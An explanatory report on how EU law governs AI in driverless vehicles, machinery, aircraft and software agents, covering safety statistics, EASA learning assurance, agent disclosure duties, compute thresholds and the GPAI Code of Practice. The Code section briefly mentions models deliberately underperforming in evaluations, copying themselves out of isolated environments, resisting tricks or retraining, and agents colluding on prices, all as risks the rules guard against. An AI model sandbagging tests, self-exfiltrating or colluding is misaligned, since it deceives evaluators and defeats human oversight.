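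At speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour, the vehicle must also avoid hitting a clearly visible pedestrian who crosses at walking pace. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 kilometres an hour before any impact. If a child runs out from behind a van, a car travelling at 50 could therefore hit the child at 30 and still meet this requirement. Another rule requires the vehicle to anticipate hidden pedestrians, so it should already have slowed down beside a row of parked vans, but the regulation does not specify by how much.

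### Thirty million hours

In a footnote, the European Commission gives an "indicative" safety figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU. A manufacturer may use another method if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, meaning no more risk than a human-driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

If 1,500 vehicles each drove 3,000 hours a year, the figure would allow about one death every two years. It is set per hour rather than per kilometre, so it is more lenient for slow vehicles. A shuttle averaging 20 kilometres an hour could cause five deaths per billion kilometres, while a lorry averaging 80 could cause only 1.25. The comparison with similar services therefore matters more than the figure itself.

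Suppose a manufacturer tried to prove the figure by driving alone, and deaths happened independently at a constant rate. By the rule of three from the lift example, the number of hours it would have to drive without a death, for 95% confidence, is about

3/10⁻⁷ = 30,000,000 hours

A test fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving ten hours a day would need more than eight years to complete the required 30 million hours without a death. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 47 million hours. A system twice as safe as the limit would have only a 22% chance of completing the 30 million hours without a death. If the manufacturer changed the driving software halfway through, it would also have to show that the earlier hours still counted.

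The Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) argues that vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers could save many lives, and that excessive expectations could delay their introduction. This is a reasonable argument about what level of safety to accept, but smaller improvements are even harder to prove. If human drivers caused exactly one death per ten million hours, a manufacturer would need about 2.7 billion hours of driving for a 50% chance of showing a 10% improvement at the usual level of confidence.

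### How tests and audits replace some of the driving

A test vehicle on ordinary roads spends most of its time in situations that reveal little about its safety. Another car might cut in dangerously once in several thousand hours, but engineers can stage dozens of such events in a day on a track and simulate millions of variations. Regulators therefore combine several kinds of evidence, each making up for a weakness in another.

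Simulation can cover rare and dangerous situations, but only if its virtual cars, sensors and pedestrians behave like real ones. The manufacturer must estimate the uncertainty of its simulations, add safety margins and compare the results with physical tests. Before approving a vehicle, an authority must also conduct or witness physical tests, which include pedestrians and cyclists crossing, a stationary motorcycle in the lane and a vehicle that swerves to reveal an obstacle. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, so the manufacturer can't simply train its system for a known test.

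Track tests cover only situations that someone has thought of, so the manufacturer also has to derive further scenarios from traffic data and expert analysis. It must show that the vehicle is no riskier than a human-driven one, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The scenario-by-scenario comparison could reveal a fleet that protects passengers at the expense of cyclists, if the manufacturer includes the right cycling scenarios.

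Audits cover the organisation that builds the system. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its safety management system, the processes it uses to find hazards, test changes and correct faults. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier for serious failings. Auditors must know the established standards for faults in vehicle electronics and for dangers that arise without a fault, such as a camera blinded by low sun. The authority still relies on spot checks of the manufacturer's own documents, using acceptance criteria the manufacturer chose. This part of the procedure depends heavily on how well the authority understands the technology.

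After approval, the manufacturer must immediately report any collision during automated driving in which someone needs medical help. It has one month to report other serious events, such as driving outside the design domain or failing to reach a safe stop. Once a year it must show whether performance on the road matches what it predicted before approval. The vehicle records events such as emergency braking and collisions, with the time, position and software version. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving 3,000 hours a year each would take almost seven years to reach 30 million hours. But injuries and near misses are more common than deaths, so they can reveal a problem much earlier.

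### Parking garages and a world regulation

Sales under the regulation have so far been limited, because manufacturers of driverless vehicles have relied on a scheme that allows 1,500 registrations of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* prepares to lift that limit, starting with valet parking. It entered into force on 24 March 2026, according to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking*. The amendment left the 10⁻⁷ footnote unchanged.

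Self-parking cars may travel at no more than 30 kilometres an hour and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path. This is stricter than the general rules, which accept that some collisions are unavoidable. However, the definition of the "smallest relevant object", which many of the tests use, is too weak. It means the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies what that is. A system that cannot detect a crawling toddler could therefore be tested with a larger dummy. The approval authority can prevent this because it sets the pass criteria and can demand additional scenarios, but a fixed minimum size would be safer.

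On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving systems and a parallel text for countries, such as the United States, that do not use the UN system of mutually recognised approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require these systems to drive at least as well as a competent human. They also require audited safety management, credible testing and monitoring after sale, much as EU law does.

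The UN rules rely on a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the parallel text sets no single performance figure. In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, welcomes rules that are not tied to particular uses. Its experts helped to write them. The FIA, the international motoring federation, is more cautious in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calling the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

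The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the main draft regulation, numbered 185, on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The objection period was still open on 6 December, so the regulation was not yet in force, although UN News had expected the rules to take effect within about a month. The Commission can later make the regulation compulsory in the EU by adding it to an annex of the vehicle safety regulation.

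### Why the AI Act reaches vehicles only indirectly

Annex I of the AI Act has two lists of product laws. Products on the first list, such as lifts, must meet the high-risk requirements directly. Vehicles and aircraft are on the second list, so a high-risk AI system in a car is exempt from nearly all of the Act. Instead, the Act amended vehicle law so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements (Articles 8 to 15) into account when it adopts detailed rules for AI safety components in self-driving vehicles.

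This duty appears in the official consolidated text of the vehicle safety regulation as of 2 August 2026. The Commission had adopted the valet-parking rules five months earlier, and their recitals do not mention the AI Act. The Commission does not appear to have issued any rules for self-driving systems under the duty by early December.

The exemption covers only high-risk systems in the vehicle, so a voice assistant in the dashboard still has to comply with the Act's transparency rules. The requirements do not apply directly to a driverless taxi, but they do apply directly to software that controls traffic lights if it is high-risk under Annex III.

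There are good arguments for this arrangement. Vehicle law already requires a public authority to approve each type of vehicle before sale, whereas most providers of Annex III systems assess their own. These authorities know about brakes and crash tests, and a second procedure could produce conflicting decisions about the same car. Carmakers also sell worldwide, so rules that match the UN's are cheaper to follow than separate European ones.

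Most of Articles 9 to 15 also have counterparts in the 2022 regulation. The safety management system covers much of the risk management in Article 9, and the event recorder provides the logs. The regulation sets rules on documentation, the operating manual, human operators and cybersecurity, and its scenario tests are more specific than anything in Article 15.

The main exception is Article 10, on data. The regulation requires manufacturers to document the data behind their simulations, but it has no general rule that a driving system's training data must be representative or free of bias. If a camera system missed one adult in 10,000 and three children in 10,000, the regulation would not expressly require the manufacturer to report the difference. The manufacturer might discover it through the duty to examine each relevant scenario, but only if it tested children separately.

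Critics can also point out that a duty to take requirements into account is weaker than a duty to apply them. The weaker duty sets no deadline for updating the existing rules, and it lets the Commission decide how much of each requirement suits vehicles. In its 2022 brief, written while the AI Act was still a draft, the Joint Research Centre recommended that approval rules cover explanation, fairness and the other requirements as well as safety and robustness, but so far they mostly have not done so.

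On balance, keeping vehicles under their own law is better for physical safety, because applying the AI Act directly would have replaced few of the existing tests with better ones. The case is weaker for data and fairness, where the Commission's scientists identified the gap before the Commission wrote the rules. The Commission could close much of that gap without changing the AI Act by requiring manufacturers to report how often their systems fail to detect children, wheelchair users and people with different skin tones.

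## What must robots and AI in aircraft meet?

The AI requirements for robots and aircraft, like those for cars, come from their own safety laws instead of directly from the AI Act. This has been true for machinery only since July 2026, and the Commission still has to write most of the requirements. For aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, published a detailed draft in November 2025.

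### What machinery law already requires

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, covers most powered machines with moving parts, from bench saws to industrial robots. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, the regulation is better suited than the directive to new technologies such as autonomous systems.

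Some of the regulation's requirements apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that changes as the machine learns. Suppose a company makes a driverless forklift truck that learns quicker routes through a warehouse. Before selling it, the company must assess the hazards that this learning could foreseeably create. Whatever the truck learns, its control system must keep it to its defined task and area, and it must be possible to correct the truck at any time. The truck must also record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year in case an authority asks for proof that the truck complies.

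Other requirements concern the people who work beside such machines. Where relevant, the truck must communicate what it is about to do in a way workers understand. The maker must also consider the psychological stress the machine may cause. The Commission's 2020 safety report found that product law largely failed to address this risk.

A machine that travels by itself must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or detect people, animals and obstacles that could create a risk. If the machine needs a supervisor, that person may watch from a distance but may only stop it, start it or send it to a safe position, and only while able to see the area where it works. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is off. This division of work is sensible because a supervisor watching by video reacts too slowly to save a worker who steps in front of the machine,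 but can keep it parked after a fault until someone has checked it.

A notified body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has fully or partly self-evolving behaviour, even if the maker follows harmonised standards. If the maker builds such a system into its own machine, the notified body assesses only that system. In a forklift that uses machine learning to detect people, for example, it would assess the detection system but not the forks.

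The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so a maker might argue that a detector trained once and then frozen does not evolve. This would make little difference for the forklift, because devices that detect people are on another list in the regulation and need an outside assessment unless the maker follows harmonised standards. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI treat a product as meeting the condition of third-party assessment even when its maker has that choice.

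### How machinery left the direct rules

The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, where the high-risk requirements apply directly, to Section B, which already covered cars and aircraft. The Commission had not proposed this, and the title of its draft listed only the AI Act and the aviation regulation as laws to amend. Parliament's negotiators and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, pushed for the change. The effort to move every regulated product sector succeeded only for machinery. KAN (2026), a German commission on workplace safety and standards, writes that the amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

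The Commission must now adopt delegated acts that add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The European Parliament and Council specify that these must reflect the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, as well as Articles 17 on quality management, 19 on keeping logs, 72 on monitoring after sale and 73 on reporting serious incidents. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act's.

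The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules start for lifts and other products still in Section A. Parliament and the Council will have two months to object, or four if either extends the period, so the Commission has to finish by spring 2028 to be safe. Makers will need the text well before then, because a robot that goes on sale in August 2028 may have been in development for years.

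### What a robot maker can use meanwhile

Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. Under the amended Machinery Regulation, a high-risk AI system that follows these standards is presumed to conform to the machinery requirements on high-risk AI, provided the Official Journal has cited the standards. The same applies to any common specifications the Commission adopts under the AI Act.

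For now, this help is mostly theoretical. The only cited standard covers quality management and would help satisfy machinery requirements that do not exist yet. The standards that should be more useful to the forklift's maker are still drafts.

The maker cannot wait for AI standards because, as EUROGIP points out, the existing health and safety requirements for machinery apply in full without them. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise makers to base the risk assessment on current technical standards and, to limit their liability, to follow the state of science and technology as well. The maker could test its detector against the draft AI standards now and record the reasons for its choices, since the delegated acts must cover the same subjects.

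### Double regulation or a gap?

Supporters of the transfer argue that one machine should not have to satisfy two laws about the same danger. The Machinery Regulation requires the forklift's maker to assess how learning could make the forklift dangerous, and Article 9 of the AI Act would have required much the same. Both laws also have rules on records, cybersecurity and human control, but the wording differs, so a maker would have had to compare them and follow the stricter rule each time.

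EUROGIP adds that a manufacturer will, in principle, not need separate conformity assessments for the AI and the machine. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because even before the amendment, the AI Act made its requirements part of a product's usual assessment and let manufacturers combine the paperwork.

The saving is clearer for notified bodies. A body that assesses high-risk AI under the AI Act needs a designation under that Act for the type of product and technology concerned. With machinery in Section B, a body that checks robots needs only its designation under machinery law. But this also removes a safeguard, because the AI Act's new designation system has separate codes for technologies such as image processing, and a body must show competence in each.

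The argument that the transfer opens a gap rests mainly on timing. The high-risk rules for lifts start in August 2028 whatever the Commission does, but those for robots start only if the Commission has written them. If it is late, the AI Act's own requirements will not apply in their place. The Commission has already missed the deadline for its guidelines on high-risk classification. However, robots will have binding rules on self-evolving behaviour from January 2027, eighteen months before anything comparable applies to lifts under the AI Act.

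The requirements could also shrink, because the list of articles that the delegated acts must reflect omits Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent people with real authority to oversee the system. A warehouse owner who buys the forklift will therefore have no such duty under either law. EU workplace law still requires employers to provide safe equipment and train the people who use it, but it does not mention an AI overseer's authority to stop the machine.

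EUROGIP says the legislators aim to reorganise the obligations, not eliminate them, and expects the result to depend on the content of the delegated acts. That assessment is fair. There are good reasons for a single set of rules, but the legislators removed the old rules before anyone had written the new ones.

### Four levels of AI in aviation

Aircraft were in Section B from the start, so the Commission must take Articles 8 to 15 into account when it writes rules on AI safety components, as it must for vehicles. The original text applied this duty to rules on aircraft design, air traffic management and drones. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended it to rules on aircrew, flight operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers, and called the change a technical correction.

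EASA published its proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's high-risk requirements and could later serve other areas of aviation. The specifications are general enough to apply to AI in a cockpit or a control tower, and a separate proposal has to connect them to the rules for each.

How much evidence a developer needs depends partly on how much authority the AI has. EASA (2026) describes four levels of authority in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. *Navigating the Runway*, from the aviation training publisher Halldale, gives their subdivisions. The examples are illustrative.

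| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information with no link to a decision | Cleaning up sensor data |
| 1A and 1B | Assists people, in 1B with their decisions | Pointing out a runway to the pilot |
| 2A and 2B | Decides or acts by itself under human oversight, in cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B) with people | Rerouting an aircraft while a controller watches |
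| 3A | Decides and acts, but people can override it | A delivery drone with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and people cannot override it | A drone that flies with nobody supervising |

The 2025 proposal covers only Level 1 and 2 systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA plans to later add generative AI, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and systems built on coded knowledge.

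EASA tests ideas in non-binding concept papers before it proposes rules. The latest, a draft released in June 2026, covers reinforcement learning and Level 3, including operations where the human user "may be either remotely present, or not present". Level 3B is hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires designers to let overseers override or stop a system where appropriate. EASA has time to resolve this. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals for Levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and none for 3B before 2050.

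### Why ordinary software certification does not fit

To certify conventional software, aviation engineers trace each requirement, such as "warn the pilot below 500 feet", through the design to particular lines of code, and test those lines. They also trace the code back to the requirements to check that all of it serves one.

A neural network's ability to recognise a runway is spread over millions of numbers acquired from examples, not written in a line of code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that the established software standard, DO-178C, doesn't work for such networks because it assumes that the same input always produces the same output. But a network whose numbers are fixed usually does meet that assumption. The harder problem, which the paper also raises, is that nobody can derive the network's behaviour from its requirements.

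EASA's answer is learning assurance, which means evidence about how the system learned. This covers the collection, selection and labelling of data, verification of the model, and tests of whether the model handles new and disturbed inputs. The developer must keep training and test data independent of each other, because a network can score well on pictures it was trained on without having learned anything general.

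The strictest parts of the proposal would also forbid safety-related systems to keep learning in service and limit how critical an AI system's function may be at first. Safety-related systems would learn offline, and the developer would introduce each update through a documented change, Halldale reports. The AI Act allows continued learning if the provider has planned for it, and machinery law allows it within a defined task and space. Aviation can be more cautious because delaying an update rarely makes an aircraft less safe, and an aircraft that changed in flight would no longer be the one EASA had approved.

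### Covering the operational design domain

As with driverless cars, a developer has to define the conditions in which its system will work. Aviation separates the operational domain, which covers the whole system, from the operational design domain, which covers the part that learns. For a camera system that helps pilots land, the operational domain might be daylight approaches to paved runways. The operational design domain would need ranges for properties such as image brightness, blur, and the runway's size and angle in the picture.

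Turning assumptions about the operation into evidence about learning is difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to do this and keep the two traceable. If the airline's manual allows landings in light rain but nobody translated "light rain" into image blur and contrast, the network may never have been trained on images of it.

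The developer must then show that the data leave no dangerous gaps inside the domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA suggests dividing the range of conditions into small multidimensional boxes, called hypercubes, and checking how much data each contains and how stable the model is there. With d conditions, k intervals for each and m images per box, the developer needs

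N = m × kᵈ

images. Suppose the landing system has six conditions, each with ten intervals, and the developer wants ten images per box. That makes a million boxes and ten million images, which is feasible with simulation. With ten conditions, the number rises to 100 billion images. A camera taking 30 a second would need more than a century.

Engineers can reduce the number of boxes by excluding impossible ones, such as bright sun at night, and by using wider intervals where the model's performance hardly changes. But both shortcuts rely on a judgement about which conditions matter. Filling every box does not prove the system is safe either, because the developer may have left out a condition, such as fresh white taxiway paint that looks like a runway marking.

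An industry standard, ED-324, is meant to supply more of the method. EUROCAE, which develops standards for aviation equipment, was drafting it with a target date of December 2026.

### Pilots, explanations and authority

EASA states that putting a human "in the loop" "is not enough", which is more direct than anything in Article 14. It asks whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions, and treats alerts, overrides, training and recovery from failure as part of the design. It is concerned about too little trust as well as too much, because a pilot can crash by ignoring a correct runway warning or by following a wrong one.

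Explanations have to suit the situation. A pilot seconds from touchdown can use a signal that the camera system's confidence is low, but has no time to read a list of the image features that lowered it. An accident investigator needs that list. The developer therefore has to design at least two kinds of explanation from the same records.

Pilots' organisations want firmer limits. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. It considers systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot follow their reasoning. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), which the association wrote with the international pilots' federation, states that AI must support pilots and never replace them.

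This position leaves little room for Level 2, where the AI takes some decisions automatically under supervision. Taken literally, it would also be stricter than current practice, since autopilots already make constant corrections without a pilot approving each one. Pilots also have jobs to protect, but their point about authority is sound when time is short, because a supervisor who cannot realistically reverse an automatic decision does not control it. EASA's question about realistic roles addresses this only if the agency is willing to refuse approval when the answer is no.

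Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists Amazon, Boeing, Thales, the training company CAE and the United States aviation authority among the members of the group that helped develop the draft.

### A second proposal that has not appeared

The consultation on the first proposal closed in February 2026. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled the second proposal for the first quarter of that year. That proposal would link the general specifications to the rules for particular areas of aviation. Under the plan, EASA would then send the Commission its formal opinion by the end of the year, and the Commission would adopt binding rules in 2027.

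That timetable seems to have slipped. EASA's September 2026 paper lists the first proposal and the new concept paper among the agency's recent work, but not a second proposal. As of 6 December, EASA does not appear to have published the second proposal or its response to comments on the first. It still plans to adopt the general specifications in 2027, and changes for the remaining areas of aviation would follow in 2028. Until the second proposal becomes law, a developer can use the draft to prepare for talks with EASA, but cannot assume that following it will lead to approval.

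### What survives the translation

| AI Act requirement | Machinery law | EASA's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Largely present already, including risks from later learning | Kept, as part of the aviation safety assessment |
| Data quality | Unwritten | Kept and made more specific through the operational design domain |
| Logs | Partly present, for safety-related decisions | Kept, as traceable records |
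| Information for users | Reshaped: the machine communicates its planned actions | Reshaped: explanations suited to the user and the moment |
| Human oversight | Reshaped: a supervisor with a few permitted commands | Reshaped: a human role that depends on the AI's level |
| Accuracy and robustness | General duties on reliability; AI measures unwritten | Reshaped as learning assurance |

Of the AI Act's requirements, risk management carries over best to machinery and aviation, because both sectors practised it long before AI. Human oversight changes most. Article 14 lists what an overseer must be able to do with any high-risk system, while machinery law reduces this to a few commands and EASA varies it with the system's authority. Both versions are easier to test than Article 14. An inspector can check whether a supervisor's console sends a forklift to a safe position, but would struggle to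 check whether a person "remains aware" of automation bias.

The sectors differ most on data quality. EASA has turned Article 10 into a demand for evidence about particular conditions, while machinery law has no equivalent yet. If the forklift's detector was trained mostly on pictures of standing adults, it might miss a worker kneeling to pick up a box. The maker's general duty to build a safe machine covers that failure, but no machinery rule yet requires the maker to check the training data for such gaps.

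Fundamental rights may be the hardest part to carry over. EASA has an ethics theme that includes fairness and privacy, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also lists environmental impact and the loss of human skills among the agency's ethical objectives. Articles 8 to 15 barely touch those last two subjects. For machinery, the legislators told the Commission to reflect those articles but empowered it to add only "health and safety requirements". The new rules can cover a detector that misses workers with darker skin, because that is a safety problem, but it is less clear whether they could cover a forklift that injures nobody but records how often each worker stops to rest.

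## What applies to software agents and to the most capable models?

Unlike cars, robots and aircraft, software agents have no safety laws of their own, so an agent that finds suppliers, negotiates prices and places orders comes under the general rules of the AI Act. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act does not treat agents as a separate category. An agent is usually an AI system built on a general-purpose model, so the rules for systems and the rules for models both apply.

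Suppose a small software company sells a purchasing agent that runs on a large developer's model, and a hotel uses the agent to order towels and food. The duties fall on three organisations:

| Organisation | Legal role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Provider of the model | Documentation, and the duties on systemic risk if the model is capable enough |
| Software company | Provider of the AI system | No prohibited manipulation; disclosure to people; the high-risk requirements if the agent has a high-risk purpose |
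| Hotel | Deployer | Labels on deepfakes and some published texts; human oversight if the agent is high-risk |

The Commission considers the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people particularly relevant to agents. To comply, a company may have to build safeguards into its agent before anyone uses it.

The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary", because the technology is new and changing fast. The AI Office has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including the evaluation of agents, and will consider further measures if it sees a need. Uuk reports that in November the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as a possible subject for its own work.

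### What an agent must disclose

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), any agent that can interact with people must tell them that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. This applies both to people who give the agent instructions and to people it deals with while carrying out a task. If a hotel's agent emails a sales manager to negotiate the price of towels, the email must include both facts.

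The software company can't always predict whom its agent will contact, because a supplier's sales address may belong to a person or to another agent. In that case, the company must design the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever the agent is reasonably likely to interact with a person. Exchanges between machines are exempt if nobody intends the output to reach a person.

The agent should also identify itself to the hotel's manager at key steps, such as when it asks for approval of an order. Key steps include those where the agent relies on another AI system's output, such as a quote from the supplier's agent.

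Interactions that are obviously with AI are exempt, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) notes that the Commission wants "almost no doubt left" in an average person's mind. AI help with writing code qualifies for the exemption. An agent must also add machine-readable marks to the content it generates that people will see, but not to its intermediate work.

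Article 50 of the Act requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI system. The Commission's guidelines go further by requiring the agent to name the person or company behind it, so that others know who gave it authority and who is accountable. This makes sense when an agent signs a contract. It is harder to justify when the agent is only comparing hotel prices, since a human buyer could do that anonymously through a broker. The guidelines are not binding, and a court might decide that this requirement has no basis in the Act.

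On 20 July the Commission approved only the content of the guidelines. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply once the Commission had formally adopted them in all language versions. By 5 November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page described them as adopted and offered 22 translations.

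### When does a model carry systemic risk?

The large developer's duties depend mainly on whether its model carries systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret these rules, and the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) notes that they cover how to estimate training compute. A common approximation for language models is

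C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Suppose the developer's model has 200 billion parameters and learns from 8 trillion tokens. Then

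C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴

This is just below the threshold. But the Act counts all compute used to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. If these take another 10²⁴ operations, the total is 1.06 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies.

The developer can check the result against its hardware. If 5,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and average 40% of that speed, together they perform 2 × 10¹⁸ a second, and the work would take about 61 days.

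A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite reaching the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that reach it. The criteria include the number of users, and the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A model trained with half the threshold compute might therefore qualify if it can work for days without help and operate other software.

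For general-purpose models as a whole, the threshold is 100 times lower. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an indicative criterion of 10²³ operations for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that many operations. By the formula above, the dataset would contain about 17 trillion tokens.

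A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified version. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, that threshold would be about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The maker of the purchasing agent only connects the model to email and ordering software and does no training, so by this test it remains the provider of a system and has no duties on systemic risk.

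The threshold does not appear to have changed by 6 December 2026. The European Commission can amend it without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans in September 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

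### From Article 55 to the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties, which CSET lists as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against cyberattacks and physical intrusion. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns these duties into ten commitments. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) chaired the expert groups that wrote it.

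Before release, the developer writes a safety and security framework that describes how it will assess risks, which safeguards it will need as the model becomes more capable, and who is responsible. The framework also estimates when the developer's models will exceed the highest risk tier they have reached so far. The developer must finalize the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it. The developer reviews the framework at least once a year.

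The developer then identifies the model's systemic risks, both the four that the Code specifies and any others. For each risk, it describes scenarios, such as criminals using the model to shut down a hospital's computers.

Evaluation has to bring out the model's full capabilities. A test will underestimate the danger if the developer runs the model for ten minutes without tools, but criminals could give it hacking software and leave it running for a week. The Code therefore requires testers to match the skills and resources of likely misusers, and to reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

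Independent outside experts must also evaluate the model, unless it is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. A developer that found nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. After release, the developer must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. The developer normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

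To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. For cyberattacks, the tiers might be:

1. The model explains known security flaws.
2. It breaks into a small company's network without help.
3. It breaks into a well-defended power grid.

At least one tier must be beyond what the model can do. The developer explains how it uses the tiers to judge the risk, and adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something or a safeguard fails. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer may not continue to develop, sell or use the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

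The safeguards can include filtering training data, refusing dangerous requests, and initially limiting access to approved users. They must withstand attempts to trick or retrain the model. The developer must also protect the model's parameters from theft. The Code's definition of an outside attacker indicates roughly the minimum protection required. It describes a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure. A developer need not take these security measures if anyone can already download a more capable model.

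The developer sends the AI Office a model report by the day of release. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It also includes the test results and at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did. The developer normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version.

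The Code also separates the people who take risks from those who check them. A company meets this requirement if, among other things, the executive who monitors systemic risk does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses on how companies should divide these roles because it finds that this area most needs clarification.

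### Where the Code covers autonomy

The chapter binds signatories only as providers of models, but they must consider how others might reasonably build those models into systems. Several passages bear on agents:

| Stage | What the Code covers | With the purchasing agent in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Ability to act autonomously, plan far ahead and use tools; level of human oversight; interaction with other AI | Could agents from several hotels collude on prices? |
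| Evaluation | Tests with tools and supporting software like those that customers will use | Test the model with email and a payment account |
| Safeguards | Identification of agents, special communication protocols, incident monitoring | Let suppliers verify which agent sent an order |
| Security | Isolated environments that stop a model from copying itself out | Run tests where the model cannot reach its own parameters |
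| Updates | New assessment if tools, computing power or use change materially | Reassess before giving the model control of a bank account |

The passage on evaluation is probably the most useful, because a model that is harmless when it only answers questions may be harmful once it has a payment account. The safeguards for agents are weaker because the Code lists them as examples, so a signatory can choose others.

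### Who signed, and what outsiders can see

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code of Practice, and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

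Kaplan has a point about some details. Article 55, for example, does not itself require outside evaluators. But the Code is voluntary, and Meta can show in another way that it complies with the Act. Refusing to sign also leaves Meta with more legal uncertainty, because it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. CSET considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes "far beyond current industry practices". This may explain some of Meta's reluctance, but it does not show that the Code exceeds the law.

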